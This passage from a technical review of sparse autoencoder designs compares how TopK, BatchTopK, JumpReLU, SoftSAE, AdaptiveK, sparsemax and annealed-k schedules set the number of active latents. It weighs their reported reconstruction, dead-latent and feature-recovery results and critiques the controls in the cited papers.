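Using fewer latents on that token can explain very little of the improvement. The passages were 128 tokens long. If TopK uses 32 latents on the marker and BatchTopK uses one, that frees 31 latents, or about 0.24 more for each of the other 127 tokens. On the earlier Gemma curve, where doubling $k$ removed 17% of the unexplained variance, that increase would remove about 0.2%. Most of the gain must come from variation among ordinary tokens or from changes in what the autoencoder learns.

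Gao and colleagues took autoencoders trained with TopK and replaced the activation with a fixed threshold, which lets the number of active latents vary. The reconstruction error was the same as with a fixed number at L0 values below the training $k$, and higher at values above it. Letting the number vary only after training therefore did not reduce the error, despite the worked example. This suggests that BatchTopK may help because the encoder and decoder adapt to a variable number during training.

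### Budgets for tokens and budgets for latents

Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, treats sparsity as a problem of matching tokens to latents. In a grid with one row per token and one column per latent, each cell holds the encoder's value for that pair, and the autoencoder may activate only $M$ cells. TopK activates the $k$ largest in each row. Mutual Choice activates the $M$ largest in the whole grid. It is essentially the same method as BatchTopK, which was developed at the same time. Feature Choice gives each column a quota, so a latent fires on the $m$ tokens where its value is largest.

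Equal quotas would force rare and common features to fire equally often. Ayonrinde found that firing frequencies in Gao and colleagues' public autoencoders approximately follow Zipf's law, the pattern in which a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. Feature Choice therefore sets the quota for the $i$-th most common latent in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{(i + \beta)^{\alpha}}$$

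with $\alpha$ about 1 and $\beta$ about 6.8 for GPT-2 small. The most common latent then gets about 14 times as many tokens as the hundredth. Equal quotas recovered over 10% less of the language model's loss.

Training starts with Mutual Choice, which can be followed by fine-tuning with Feature Choice. The first phase includes an extra loss that works like AuxK but acts on latents that are close to dying. These are in the least active quarter and fire less than 60% as often as the Zipf curve predicts for their rank.

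On layer 6 of GPT-2 small, both designs recovered more of the language model's loss than TopK at the same sparsity. At a width of about 6,000, neither Feature Choice nor TopK had any dead latents, while a standard ReLU autoencoder had 9%. Ayonrinde also reports no dead latents at widths of 16 million and 34 million. The OpenAI and Anthropic autoencoders of those widths had some, but those teams worked with much larger language models, so the comparison isn't controlled.

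Feature Choice also prevents dead latents largely by design. A latent with a quota of at least one fires somewhere in every batch, whether or not it helps with any of the tokens. A low dead-latent count is therefore weaker evidence of a useful dictionary here than it is for TopK. Very wide autoencoders also need very large batches to meet these quotas. With 34 million latents and an L0 of 100, a batch must contain at least 340,000 tokens for every latent to fire once.

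A budget can also be shared across layers. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) does this for transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict the output of a layer's computation instead of copying its input. For each token, it ranks the latents from all layers together and activates a fixed total. The number of active latents can vary between layers but not between tokens, so selection never depends on other tokens in a batch.

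### Sharing can make features harder to recover

On artificial data with known features, a fixed $k$ has sometimes worked far better than a shared budget. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built activation vectors from 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions. Each feature was present on 0.625% of inputs, for a true L0 of 20. They trained autoencoders with 3,200 latents at that L0 and counted a feature as recovered if some decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

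In one experiment, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. BatchTopK recovered three out of 3,200, although it explained about 67% of the variance. In a second experiment, some features were much more common than others, as they are in real language models. All the designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and BatchTopK recovered between 7% and 9%.

This is the opposite of what the case for sharing predicts. In the first experiment, the number of features per input had a standard deviation of about 4.5, so only about 9% of inputs contained exactly 20 features. TopK used the wrong number on nearly all of the others and still found the features. This result also conflicts with the theorem on feature mixing, which implied that a fixed $k$ would leave some pressure to mix features even at the true L0. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a hard limit on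 every input leaves training fewer alternative solutions. JumpReLU failed in the same way as BatchTopK, so BatchTopK's single threshold can't be the main cause.

It is uncertain how far the result carries over to language models. With so many random directions in 100 dimensions, the typical feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with its nearest neighbour. In the *SynthSAEBench* data from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, the similarity is 0.15, and BatchTopK and JumpReLU both do fairly well. But that benchmark's main comparison leaves out plain TopK, so it doesn't show whether TopK would keep its advantage there.

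TopK's success also depends on choosing $k$ well. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, describes another artificial test in which the number of features varied between inputs. TopK recovered 98.4% of the features at $k = 20$ but only 23.4% at $k = 50$. A shared budget may still be the better choice for a language model, but its lower reconstruction error is not good evidence that its latents match the model's features.

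### One threshold for every latent

BatchTopK lets the number of active latents vary between tokens, but it applies the same threshold to every latent. This is a problem when latents activate on different scales. Suppose one latent has values near 10 when its feature is present, and interference can raise it to 3 when the feature is absent. A second latent has values near 2 when its feature is present and at most 0.5 otherwise. A shared threshold below 3 lets the first latent activate when its feature is absent, while any threshold above 2 silences the second. JumpReLU can set a separate threshold for each, 3 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

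An encoder bias can partly make up for this by lowering the first latent's values, including the false ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that BatchTopK relies on biases much more than JumpReLU does, and that its biases vary much more from latent to latent.

They compared BatchTopK and JumpReLU on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, training on a billion tokens. At low L0, both did poorly on sparse probing and had similar decoder directions, as judged by $c_{\text{dec}}$. At high L0, JumpReLU did much better on probing, and its $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose much less. Its $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at an L0 of about 250 to 300, compared with about 200 for BatchTopK.

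Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that the shared threshold is part of the reason, since at an L0 of 750 some BatchTopK latents already seemed to fire too often and others too rarely. JumpReLU's thresholds also spread further apart as L0 rose, which supports this. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separate thresholds, because the two designs also differ in training. Their version of JumpReLU passes gradients through the thresholds to the rest of the autoencoder, so the weights and thresholds can adjust to each other, while BatchTopK's cutoff receives no gradient.

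JumpReLU is also somewhat robust to a badly chosen sparsity setting. In the artificial data with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, JumpReLU's L0 stayed close to 11 across a wide range of penalty coefficients. This is probably because a well-trained latent has a gap between its values when the feature is absent and when it is present, so moving the threshold within that gap doesn't change when the latent fires. BatchTopK with $k = 18$, by contrast, has to keep 18 latents per input on average, even if only 11 features are present.

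This advantage disappears if a researcher trains JumpReLU towards a fixed target L0, since the penalty then pushes L0 towards the target even if the target is wrong. It is also unclear how strongly L0 settles near a correct value in language models, where nobody knows the true L0 and the gaps may be less clean. The evidence gives little reason to prefer either design for an L0 at or below the probing peak near 200, but JumpReLU is the safer choice above it.

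### Does the count follow complexity or size?

BatchTopK compares only activation values, so it can give a vector more latents just because the vector is longer. Bussmann and colleagues instead interpret the varying count as a sign that it gives complex inputs more latents. Suppose one vector has coefficients 3, 2 and 2, and another has the same features at 6, 4 and 4. They are equally complex, but if they share four active latents, the longer vector gets three and the shorter one gets one. This allocation minimises the total squared error, which gives more weight to long vectors. The error is 8, compared with 20 for TopK with $k = 2$.

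Scaling every activation vector to the same length, as Gao and colleagues and Ayonrinde do, removes this bias, but the number of active latents still doesn't measure an input's complexity. A vector of length 1 made of $m$ equally strong perpendicular features has coefficients of $1/\sqrt{m}$. With a threshold of 0.15, all the latents fire for 40 features (coefficients of 0.158) and none fire for 50 (coefficients of 0.141). Real coefficients are less even, so the change would be more gradual, but an input with many weak features can still get fewer latents than a simpler one.

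The start-of-text token is the clearest case where the number of latents used roughly matches the token's complexity. Its activation vector is always the same, so one latent could reproduce it. Ayonrinde's autoencoder uses about ten, fewer than on most tokens but more than necessary. Bussmann and colleagues did not compare latent counts on ordinary tokens with an independent measure of complexity. By contrast, *AdaptiveK* (2025) estimates complexity first and uses that estimate to set the number of latents.

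BatchTopK also does not account for how complexity might change over a passage. *Priors in Time* (2025) shows that BatchTopK's training objective implicitly assumes that the number of active latents on each token is an independent draw from the same distribution, regardless of the token's position or the text before it. The encoder can still activate more latents later in a passage if the activation vectors require them, but the objective does not encourage this pattern.

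Activation size affects how BatchTopK divides its budget among latents as well as among tokens. In *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*, Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that the method creates an "activation lottery", in which rare, very large values crowd out smaller but more informative ones. They instead score each latent over the whole batch, for example by the combined size of its values, and let only the $k\ell$ highest-scoring latents compete for the batch's budget. A small $\ell$ favours latents that are active on many tokens.

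On Pythia-160M, values of $\ell$ between 3 and 5 improved sparse probing and reduced feature absorption when the score was based on size, with a modest increase in reconstruction error. BatchTopK still reconstructed better and had the best balance between error and automated interpretability. The autoencoders were trained on only 25 million tokens, a fortieth of the number Bussmann and colleagues used, so the differences could shrink with longer training. The artificial test designed to expose the lottery was also inconclusive. BatchTopK explained about 99% of the variance, while the alternatives trained unstably and did much worse. Oozeer and colleagues had not yet measured which features either design recovered.

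## Does it help to predict how many latents each input needs?

With BatchTopK, the number of active latents on an input results from ranking values across a batch. Several later designs set this number separately for each input, and two of them train a predictor for it. The reasoning is that inputs differ in complexity. For example, a photograph of a bird against a clear sky seems to need fewer concepts than one of a crowded street full of shop signs.

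Even if that is true, a predictor may not be needed. In the idealised case where features are perpendicular and latent values are correct, a shared budget already gives the lowest error, so a predictor can at best match it. Stępień and colleagues reply that several high values on one input may be redundant rather than signs of distinct concepts, so a separate module should decide how many to keep. Testing whether such a module helps requires comparing it with BatchTopK at the same L0.

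### Complexity scores from a language model

*AdaptiveK* measures complexity with GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, rather than with the autoencoder. GPT-4.1-mini rated 250,000 passages from 0 to 10 on vocabulary, syntax, density of ideas, specialised knowledge, logical structure and reliance on outside context. A weighted average of the six ratings is the passage's complexity score. A linear probe then learns to predict this score from the activation vector at the passage's last token. On Pythia-70M, its predictions correlated at 0.72 with the scores of new passages. A small neural network reached 0.74, so a linear function captures most of what is predictable.

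A sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, turns the predicted score $c$ into a number of latents:

$$k = 20 + \frac{320 - 20}{1 + e^{-6(c/10 - 0.5)}}$$

A score of 5 gives 170 latents, 3.18 gives 95 and 9.19 gives 298. An ordinary TopK activation then keeps that many latents. Training starts with the probe alone, continues with the autoencoder while the probe stays fixed, and adjusts both together in the last tenth of the steps. A penalty keeps the probe close to its original weights in that phase, so that $k$ still follows the complexity labels.

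The reported gains are large. On language models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, AdaptiveK had lower reconstruction error than seven other designs, including TopK and BatchTopK, at comparable L0. It also scored 0.62 on RAVEL, well above TopK at similar sparsity. RAVEL tests whether changing a few latents can alter one fact about an entity without altering others, such as changing Paris's country to Japan while keeping its language French.

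But each of these autoencoders trained on only 250,000 activation vectors, one per passage, because the labels cost money. That is about 122 batches, or 15 vectors for each of the 16,384 latents. Bussmann and colleagues trained BatchTopK on 4,000 times as many vectors. The baselines in the reconstruction comparison used the same small dataset, so AdaptiveK may simply learn faster at the start.

Short training may also explain why AdaptiveK scored better on feature absorption than public autoencoders trained on 2,000 times as much data. Absorption requires specific latents, and an autoencoder with so little training may not have formed many yet. Karvonen and colleagues had already seen an apparently low absorption score disappear after better training.

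The paper's tests of different settings allow a rough check on whether varying $k$ helps. On Gemma-2-2B, a steeper sigmoid widened the range of $k$ from 143–225 to 58–315 and raised the average from 188 to 232, but explained variance rose only from 0.738 to 0.742. When a higher maximum raised the average from 214 to 313, explained variance rose by 0.025. On that trend, the steeper sigmoid's higher average alone should have added about 0.01, so the wider range doesn't seem to have helped. The differences are small, however, and the paper gives explained variance as 0.743 in one table and 0.80 in another for what appears to be the same setting.

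*AdaptiveK* also presents the method as a way to avoid tuning $k$, since one training run covers many sparsity levels. The researcher still has to choose the minimum and maximum $k$, and the maximum affects both L0 and fidelity. Doubling the maximum to 640 raised the average $k$ to 415 and explained variance to 0.789.

### A count learned from reconstruction error

SoftSAE, the method that Stępień and colleagues introduced in May 2026, doesn't use complexity labels. A network with one hidden layer reads the activation vector $x$ and predicts

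$$\hat{k} = \sigma(\mathrm{MLP}(x)) \cdot k_{\max}$$

where $\sigma$ is a sigmoid with values between 0 and 1. They set $k_{\max}$ to twice the target average, so with a target of 40, no input can have more than 80 active latents.

The predictor has to learn from the reconstruction error, but an ordinary TopK rule gives it no gradient. Raising $\hat{k}$ from 31.2 to 31.3 leaves the same 31 latents active, so the error doesn't change. During training, SoftSAE therefore uses a soft top-k rule, which multiplies each latent by a weight between 0 and 1. The weights add up to $\hat{k}$ and are close to 1 for the largest values and close to 0 for the rest. A small increase in $\hat{k}$ then slightly raises some weights and changes the error, and the predictor can learn from that change whether more latents would help on this input.

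Without a cost, the predictor would always ask for more. SoftSAE adds a softplus penalty, a smooth version of a penalty that starts only when the average exceeds the target $k$:

$$S = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln\left(1 + e^{\beta(\mathbb{E}[\hat{k}] - k)}\right)$$

With $\beta = 5$, the slope of the penalty is about 0.007 when the average is one latent below the target, 0.5 at the target and 0.993 one latent above it. Individual inputs can go over the target as long as others stay under it. The small slope below the target leaves a safety margin, which is useful because autoencoders trained without one tended to activate too many latents at inference.

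Soft selection lets a model meet the budget without producing a sparse code. Suppose 1,000 latents each have a weight of 0.001. Together they use one unit of the budget, as much as a single fully selected latent, but the decoder still receives 1,000 separate numbers. If its directions are long enough, it can amplify these numbers and use them to reconstruct the input. The code then counts as sparse under the budget, even though much of the information is in latents that count as almost inactive. Hard selection would remove their contribution and make the reconstruction worse.

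To prevent this, the last phase of training freezes the predictor, rounds $\hat{k}$ to a whole number and uses ordinary TopK. On Gemma-2-2B, this phase lasts 10,000 of about 146,000 steps. The encoder and decoder have to learn to work without the tiny weights, but the predictor can no longer adjust to the change.

### SoftSAE against TopK and BatchTopK at equal L0

On Gemma-2-2B with a target of 40, SoftSAE explained 0.846 of the variance and TopK explained 0.857, but SoftSAE's L0, the average number of latents it used, was only 36.7. On CLIP with a target of 140, SoftSAE explained slightly more than TopK, 0.935 compared with 0.933, but its L0 was 149.3. The published tables have enough points to estimate how the methods compare at equal L0. The last two columns below contain estimates interpolated between neighbouring points on the TopK and BatchTopK curves, treating explained variance as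 linear in the logarithm of L0.

| Activations | SoftSAE: L0 | SoftSAE: explained variance | TopK at that L0 | BatchTopK at that L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.6 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.868 |
| CLIP | 104.2 | 0.906 | 0.908 | 0.909 |
| CLIP | 149.3 | 0.935 | 0.939 | 0.941 |
| CLIP | 187.2 | 0.954 | 0.958 | 0.959 |
| CLIP | 223.5 | 0.968 | 0.971 | 0.973 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 36.7 | 0.846 | 0.853 | 0.855 |
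| Gemma-2-2B | 74.4 | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.881 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 152.7 | 0.891 | 0.903 | 0.904 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 302.4 | 0.920 | 0.925 | 0.928 |

At equal L0, SoftSAE's small lead over TopK on CLIP disappears, and BatchTopK is ahead in every row. Stępień and colleagues describe SoftSAE as slightly better than BatchTopK on CLIP, but their numbers don't support this at equal L0. The last row hardly depends on interpolation, because BatchTopK's measured L0 there was 302.3. The gaps are modest. On Gemma at an L0 of 36.7, SoftSAE leaves about 5% more variance unexplained than TopK would, and TopK would need only about 31 latents per input to match SoftSAE.

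SoftSAE does better on feature absorption. With a target of 40, its absorption score on Gemma was 0.226, compared with 0.275 for TopK and 0.267 for BatchTopK. Its score was lower than BatchTopK's at all five targets and lower than TopK's at four. In these experiments, a lower L0 mostly went with more absorption, so SoftSAE's lower L0 can't explain the improvement. However, Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries, scored 0.056 at the same target with almost the same explained variance (0.845). SoftSAE had less absorption than Matryoshka only at the highest target, 320.

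Training on Gemma took about 6 hours for SoftSAE and 2.5 hours for the baselines. The soft top-k rule causes most of the extra training time and becomes a bottleneck in wide autoencoders, such as those with 65,536 latents. For a researcher who wants accurate reconstruction at a given L0, these results favour BatchTopK, which also trains faster.

### Sparsemax: a count from the gaps between scores

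An activation function can also set the number of active latents without a predictor. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention*, use sparsemax, a function that turns a list of scores into weights that are never negative and add up to 1. Their autoencoder borrows the attention operation of transformers. It compares the activation vector with a learned key for each latent to get a score $s_i$, and the reconstruction is a weighted sum of learned value vectors. The weights are

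$$w_i = \max(s_i - \tau, 0), \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

The second condition determines the threshold $\tau$ for each input. If the scores are 0.9, 0.3 and 0, then $\tau$ is 0.1 and the weights are 0.8, 0.2 and 0. If the scores are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, then $\tau$ is about 0.07 and all three latents are active. An input therefore activates fewer latents when one score is much larger than the rest.

Sparsemax varies the number of active latents, but that number also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling scores of 0.9 and 0.3 gives 1.8 and 0.6, which leaves only the first latent active because its score exceeds the second by more than 1. In this design the scores are proportional to the activation vector, so a longer vector with the same features can get fewer latents. Under BatchTopK, a longer vector can get more. Training can also change the scale of all the scores at once, so the average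 L0 reflects what helps reconstruction under this rule and isn't an independent estimate of how many concepts are present.

On GPT-2 small, the sparsemax autoencoder had lower reconstruction error than TopK and BatchTopK at all four widths. This is weak evidence, because Wang and colleagues used $k = 32$ for the baselines and did not match L0. The sparsemax error on OpenWebText also rises from 0.005 with 3,072 latents to 0.038 with 6,144, then falls to 0.004 with 12,288, and the TopK error rises and falls at the same widths. A wider dictionary shouldn't make the error seven times larger, so something else probably differed between the runs.

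The image experiments include a better comparison. On ImageNet, the sparsemax autoencoder used 24 latents per input on average, so Wang and colleagues retrained TopK and BatchTopK with $k = 24$. They kept only the latents that fire most often for each class and measured how well CLIP could still classify photographs of food. With ten latents per class, accuracy was 59.2% for sparsemax and 49.5% for BatchTopK. With 50, both scored about 69%, and with all latents, sparsemax scored 80.0% and BatchTopK 75.6%.

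That is an advantage over BatchTopK at a roughly matched L0, though only on one dataset. It may not come from the varying count, since the designs also differ in architecture and in how they compute the values of active latents. An ImageNet ablation separates the effects of the architecture and the activation function, but it compares sparsemax only with ReLU, not with BatchTopK. Switching from ReLU to sparsemax produced most of the gain. With ten latents per class, a ReLU autoencoder reached 22.2%, the attention architecture with ReLU 24.1%, an ordinary encoder with sparsemax 39.7%, and the full design 42.1%.

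### Adding latents until the norm matches

*Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (Lee, Davies and colleagues, 2025) uses the length of each input's activation vector to set the number of latents. If the decoder directions have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, the squared latent values add up to the squared length of the vector. The paper's top-AFA rule sorts the latents by size and keeps the largest ones, choosing the number whose combined length is closest to that of the input. An extra loss term, with weight $\lambda_{\text{AFA}}$, also penalizes the difference between the two lengths during training.

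The rule varies the count between inputs, but it does little to make the code sparse. If an input consists of four perpendicular features with strengths 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the latents have exactly those values, the activation vector has length 5.48. The largest latent alone gives a length of 4, the largest two give 5, the largest three give 5.39 and all four give 5.48, so the rule selects all four to match the lengths. It selects fewer latents than there are features only if the encoder overestimates some values or the directions overlap.

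The theorem behind the rule also gives no useful guarantee at realistic widths. It bounds the error in terms of $\varepsilon$, the largest cosine similarity between any two decoder directions. With $h$ latents, the upper bound on the squared length of the latent vector exists only if $\varepsilon(h-1)$ is less than 1. For the 12,288 latents that Lee and colleagues trained on GPT-2 small, $\varepsilon$ would have to be below about 0.00008, but any 12,288 directions in 768 dimensions include a pair with a cosine similarity of at least 0.035.

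Top-AFA activated about 2,000 latents per input at the recommended $\lambda_{\text{AFA}}$ of 1/32, more than twice the number of input dimensions. On layer 6, it left 0.000164 of the variance unexplained with an L0 of 2,037, while BatchTopK left 0.000165 unexplained with an L0 of 1,024. Both used more active latents than there are dimensions, so their near-perfect reconstruction is weak evidence of a good sparse autoencoder.

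The method also still needs tuning. Lowering $\lambda_{\text{AFA}}$ to 1/128 reduced L0 on layer 6 to 315, but the unexplained share rose to 0.132. BatchTopK left only 0.024 unexplained with an L0 of 256.

### Penalties that leave the count fixed

*Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) adds sparsity penalties to TopK but still gives every input $k$ latents. The penalties act on the encoder's values before the selection, and only on latents that at least one input in the batch selects. Without this restriction, one of the paper's CLIP autoencoders had 2,514 dead latents out of 8,192 instead of 40.

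One version penalises the values of latents that are not among the $k$ largest on a given input, which pushes those values toward zero. The other penalises $\|a\|_1 / \|a\|_2$, where $a$ is the list of encoder values. The square of this ratio works as an effective number of active latents. It is 4 for four equal values, 3.3 for the values 4, 3, 2 and 1, and 1.9 for the values 7, 1, 1 and 1. This penalty concentrates the code in a few large values even though $k$ stays the same.

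Jacquier and colleagues tested both on three image models and two datasets, with three training seeds for each setting. They scored each latent by how similar the images that activate it are to one another. On a supervised vision transformer with Open Images and $k = 32$, the penalty on unselected latents raised the average score from 0.189 to 0.290, while explained variance stayed at about 0.66. On SigLIP2, another image model, the score on ImageNet rose only from 0.586 to 0.594. They measured similarity with the same model that supplied the activations, but the penalty also did better in a check against ImageNet's class labels.

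The ratio penalty affected this score less, but it reduced the harm to reconstruction from using a smaller $k$ at inference than in training. An autoencoder trained this way might suit a budget that varies by input, but the experiments changed $k$ for all inputs at once and did not include BatchTopK.

These gains show that latents can become more coherent without any change in how many fire on each input. Besides varying that number, SoftSAE uses a soft selection that changes how the autoencoder learns, and AdaptiveK adds an L1 penalty to its loss. Either change could improve the latents even if every input had the same budget.

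### Does the count track concepts?

The best evidence that inputs need different numbers of latents comes from data with a known structure. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) generated five clusters of points in a 128-dimensional space. Each cluster represented one concept, and the clusters varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK used the same number of latents for every cluster and explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ exceeded the cluster's dimension. ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents for higher-dimensional clusters, without any predictor. So did SpaDE, an earlier sparsemax autoencoder that scores latents by their distance from the input. At one setting, the number of latents SpaDE used for each cluster almost equalled the cluster's true dimension.

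The pattern found in artificial clusters also appeared in a small transformer trained on sentences from an artificial grammar. Different parts of speech occupied different numbers of dimensions, and TopK needed a different $k$ to reconstruct each one well.

These results support varying the number of latents per input, but in the cluster experiment that number doesn't measure how many concepts an input contains. Every input contained exactly one concept, yet an accurate reconstruction could take up to 126 latents. The extra latents describe a high-dimensional concept in more detail.

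SoftSAE's predictor responds to visual content, at least in part. Stępień and colleagues found that images with low predicted latent counts mostly show one object on a plain background, often a bird, and that images with high counts tend to contain text or several objects. The prediction fell when they removed content from complex images, but it fell less when they covered the content with black rectangles than when they blurred it or filled the area in to match the background. The sharp edges of the rectangles apparently raise the prediction, as added content would. They did not compare the predictions with the number of labelled objects in an image, which would be a more direct test.

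The number of latents AdaptiveK uses tracks how difficult a passage is for a reader, as judged by GPT-4.1-mini. The judge's instructions mention rare words, the passive voice and the background knowledge a text assumes. A passage can be hard in these ways without its last token having many features. The labels also describe whole passages, so they don't train the probe to give a comma fewer latents than a technical term in the same passage. On Gemma-2-9B, the average predicted $k$ was 267 at the tenth token and 290 at the thousandth. The plots in *AdaptiveK* show $k$ rising with complexity, which the formula guarantees whenever the probe works. It would be more informative to know whether a plain TopK autoencoder reconstructs complex passages worse than simple ones.

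To test whether predicting the number of latents for each input helps, one could shuffle the predicted counts among inputs after training and measure how much reconstruction worsens. Shuffling keeps the average and spread of the counts the same. Training the same autoencoder with a constant count could show whether adaptive training improves the latents. Neither SoftSAE nor AdaptiveK includes these controls. BatchTopK, which has no predictor, reconstructed better than SoftSAE where it had ample training and nearly the same L0.

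## Does it help to lower the number of active latents during training?

The number of active latents can also change during training, usually from many to few. Makhzani and Frey (2014) did this in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, which proposed the TopK rule. To train an autoencoder with $k = 15$ on MNIST digits, they started at $k = 100$, lowered $k$ linearly to 15 over the first half of training, and kept it there for the rest.

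Their reason was that TopK trains only the latents it selects. Suppose $k = 1$ and two latents have values of 0.8 and 0.7 on some input. Training adjusts only the first latent to fit the input better, which widens its lead on similar inputs. With $k = 2$, training would adjust both. When $k$ is small from the start, a few latents come to represent groups of similar images in the first passes through the data, much as in k-means clustering, and the others stay untrained. Starting at $k = 100$ gives every latent a good chance of being selected.

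The latents still have to change a lot as $k$ falls. In the same experiments, autoencoders with $k = 100$ learned small, local pieces of digits, and those with smaller $k$ learned longer strokes. A schedule can keep a latent alive, but the direction that latent learns early may not suit the final $k$.

### Preventing dead latents or reviving them

AuxK, the auxiliary loss described earlier, addresses the same problem by training dead latents on the error left over from the live ones. A schedule is meant to keep latents from dying early in training, whereas AuxK can revive them at any time.

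Gao and colleagues found that AuxK removes almost all dead latents by the end of training and isn't very sensitive to its settings. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso scale the AuxK loss down when few latents are dead, so that it interferes less with the autoencoder. When AuxK removes almost all dead latents, a schedule has few left to prevent.

AuxK can leave some latents unused when the code is very sparse. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) applies TopK autoencoders to a weather-forecasting network. Some of the sparser autoencoders never used all their latents, even with the auxiliary loss.

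*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) relied on a schedule, with no auxiliary loss, to train 256 TopK autoencoders on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta. Over the first 10% of training, $k$ fell from 4,096, the number of entries in the activation vector, to 50. In an autoencoder with 32,768 latents, the average latent can therefore fire on up to one token in eight at the start, but on at most one in 655 once $k$ reaches 50.

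When the team had kept $k$ fixed, some latents did not become active until halfway through training. Since they did eventually become active, this suggests that a schedule saves time, but not that it makes the finished autoencoder better. The team reports that dead latents were rarely a problem, but does not compare finished autoencoders trained with and without the schedule.

### The same final k with and without a schedule

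Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closest to a controlled test in *CSRv2*. They use TopK autoencoders to compress embeddings, the vectors that search systems compare to find similar texts or images, and they want $k$ to be as small as 2. Although all their autoencoders use AuxK, about 70% of the latents were dead at $k = 4$ on image embeddings, and about 90% at $k = 2$. Lowering $k$ linearly from 64 over the first 70% of training reduced the number of dead latents at $k = 2$ by 70%.

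They also tested the codes on tasks such as classifying and retrieving text. They trained some of the autoencoders only on the embeddings, and others also on labels, such as which texts belong to the same class. The table gives the average score with a constant $k$ and the number of points the schedule added.

| Final k | No labels: constant k | No labels: gain from schedule | Labels: constant k | Labels: gain from schedule |
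|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44.2 | 1.2 | 49.1 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 52.9 | 1.6 | 56.4 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 58.2 | 0.6 | 60.1 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 61.4 | 0.5 | 63.0 | 0.8 |
| 32 | 64.6 | 0.6 | 65.5 | 0.3 |
| 64 | 66.7 | 0.7 | 67.3 | 0.3 |

The schedule helped in all twelve comparisons, and it helped most at $k = 2$ and $k = 4$, where AuxK had left most latents dead. At $k = 32$ and $k = 64$, which are within the usual range for interpretability work, it added less than a point. The scores have no error bars, so it's hard to know whether a gain that small would appear with a different random seed. Good task scores also don't show that individual latents match features, and at $k = 2$ most latents are probably mixtures of features.

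Linear, exponential and cosine schedules gave similar gains, as did schedules lasting from 30% to 90% of training. The schedule also worked better than a combined loss that trained on six values of $k$ at once, from 2 to 64. With a final $k$ of 2, the classification scores were 66.4 for the schedule and 61.8 for the combined loss, which took almost twice as long to train. One possible reason is that the combined loss trains the latents to work at large $k$ until the end, while the schedule lets them specialise for a small one.

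Stępień and colleagues tested schedules in SoftSAE, their method for predicting a separate $k$ for each input. They annealed the target $k$ over 1,600 of 40,000 training steps on CLIP, and over 1,464 of about 146,000 steps on Gemma-2-2B. They also annealed the temperature, which controls how sharply the soft top-k rule separates selected latents from the rest. Removing the annealing slightly worsened reconstruction on CLIP. They did not run this ablation on Gemma or measure its effect on the latents' interpretability.

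They suggest that annealing helps because it makes training with the soft rule more like inference, which uses ordinary TopK. This explanation has little to do with dead latents. If it is right, the result gives little evidence about whether a schedule would help an autoencoder that uses ordinary TopK throughout.

### A claimed limit on sparsity

Roy, Misra and Singh (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification*, lowered $k$ gradually and still ended up with many dead latents. They trained autoencoders with 8,192 latents on a small image model's activations, using two sets of artificial images, dSprites (simple shapes that vary in five ways) and Shapes3D (coloured scenes that vary in six). They kept $k$ at 500 for five epochs (passes through the data), lowered it to 50 along a cosine curve over the next 40, and held it there for the last five.

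| | dSprites: dead latents | Shapes3D: dead latents |
|---|---|---|
| At k = 500 | 1.2% | 4.8% |
| At k = 50 | 34.4% | 62.7% |
| After 100 more epochs at k = 50 | 34.7% | 59.8% |

Roy and colleagues conclude that extreme sparsity destroys interpretable latents, whatever the algorithm or the length of training. But they did not train an autoencoder at $k = 50$ from the start. Without that control, we can't tell whether the schedule caused latents to die, preserved some that a constant $k$ would have lost, or made no difference. They also kept training the image model while $k$ fell, so the activation vectors were changing too.

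Their method of reviving latents may explain the lack of recovery. They adjusted biases to favour inactive latents and reset any latent that had been silent for more than five epochs, but only when over half of all latents were dead. They describe no auxiliary loss like AuxK. During the extra training on dSprites, the share of dead latents stayed near 35%, so the reset would not have triggered. On Shapes3D the share was above half, and a few latents recovered.

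To show that the result doesn't depend on TopK, Roy and colleagues repeated the experiment with an L1 penalty that grew during training. This left 41.7% of latents dead on dSprites and 90.6% on Shapes3D. But the L1 autoencoders were sparser than the TopK ones, with about 33 to 41 active latents (99.5% to 99.6% sparsity) compared with 50. The paper makes this gap look larger by giving TopK's sparsity as 90%, which is the reduction from 500 to 50 active latents. With 50 of 8,192 latents active, the sparsity is 99.4%.

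A plot of one L1 run on Shapes3D also shows about 90% of latents dead from the start, so the gradual increase in the penalty can't have killed them. This run therefore provides little evidence about the effect of tightening sparsity during training.

Their definition of a dead latent is also broad, covering any that fires on fewer than 0.1% of images. The average latent at $k = 50$ fires on 0.6%. On 80,000 images, the size of the Shapes3D validation set, a latent could fire on 79 images and still count as dead. But halving the threshold to 0.05% lowered the share of dead latents by less than one percentage point on both datasets, which means few latents fell between the two thresholds. The published thresholds don't show how many of the remaining dead latents never fired.

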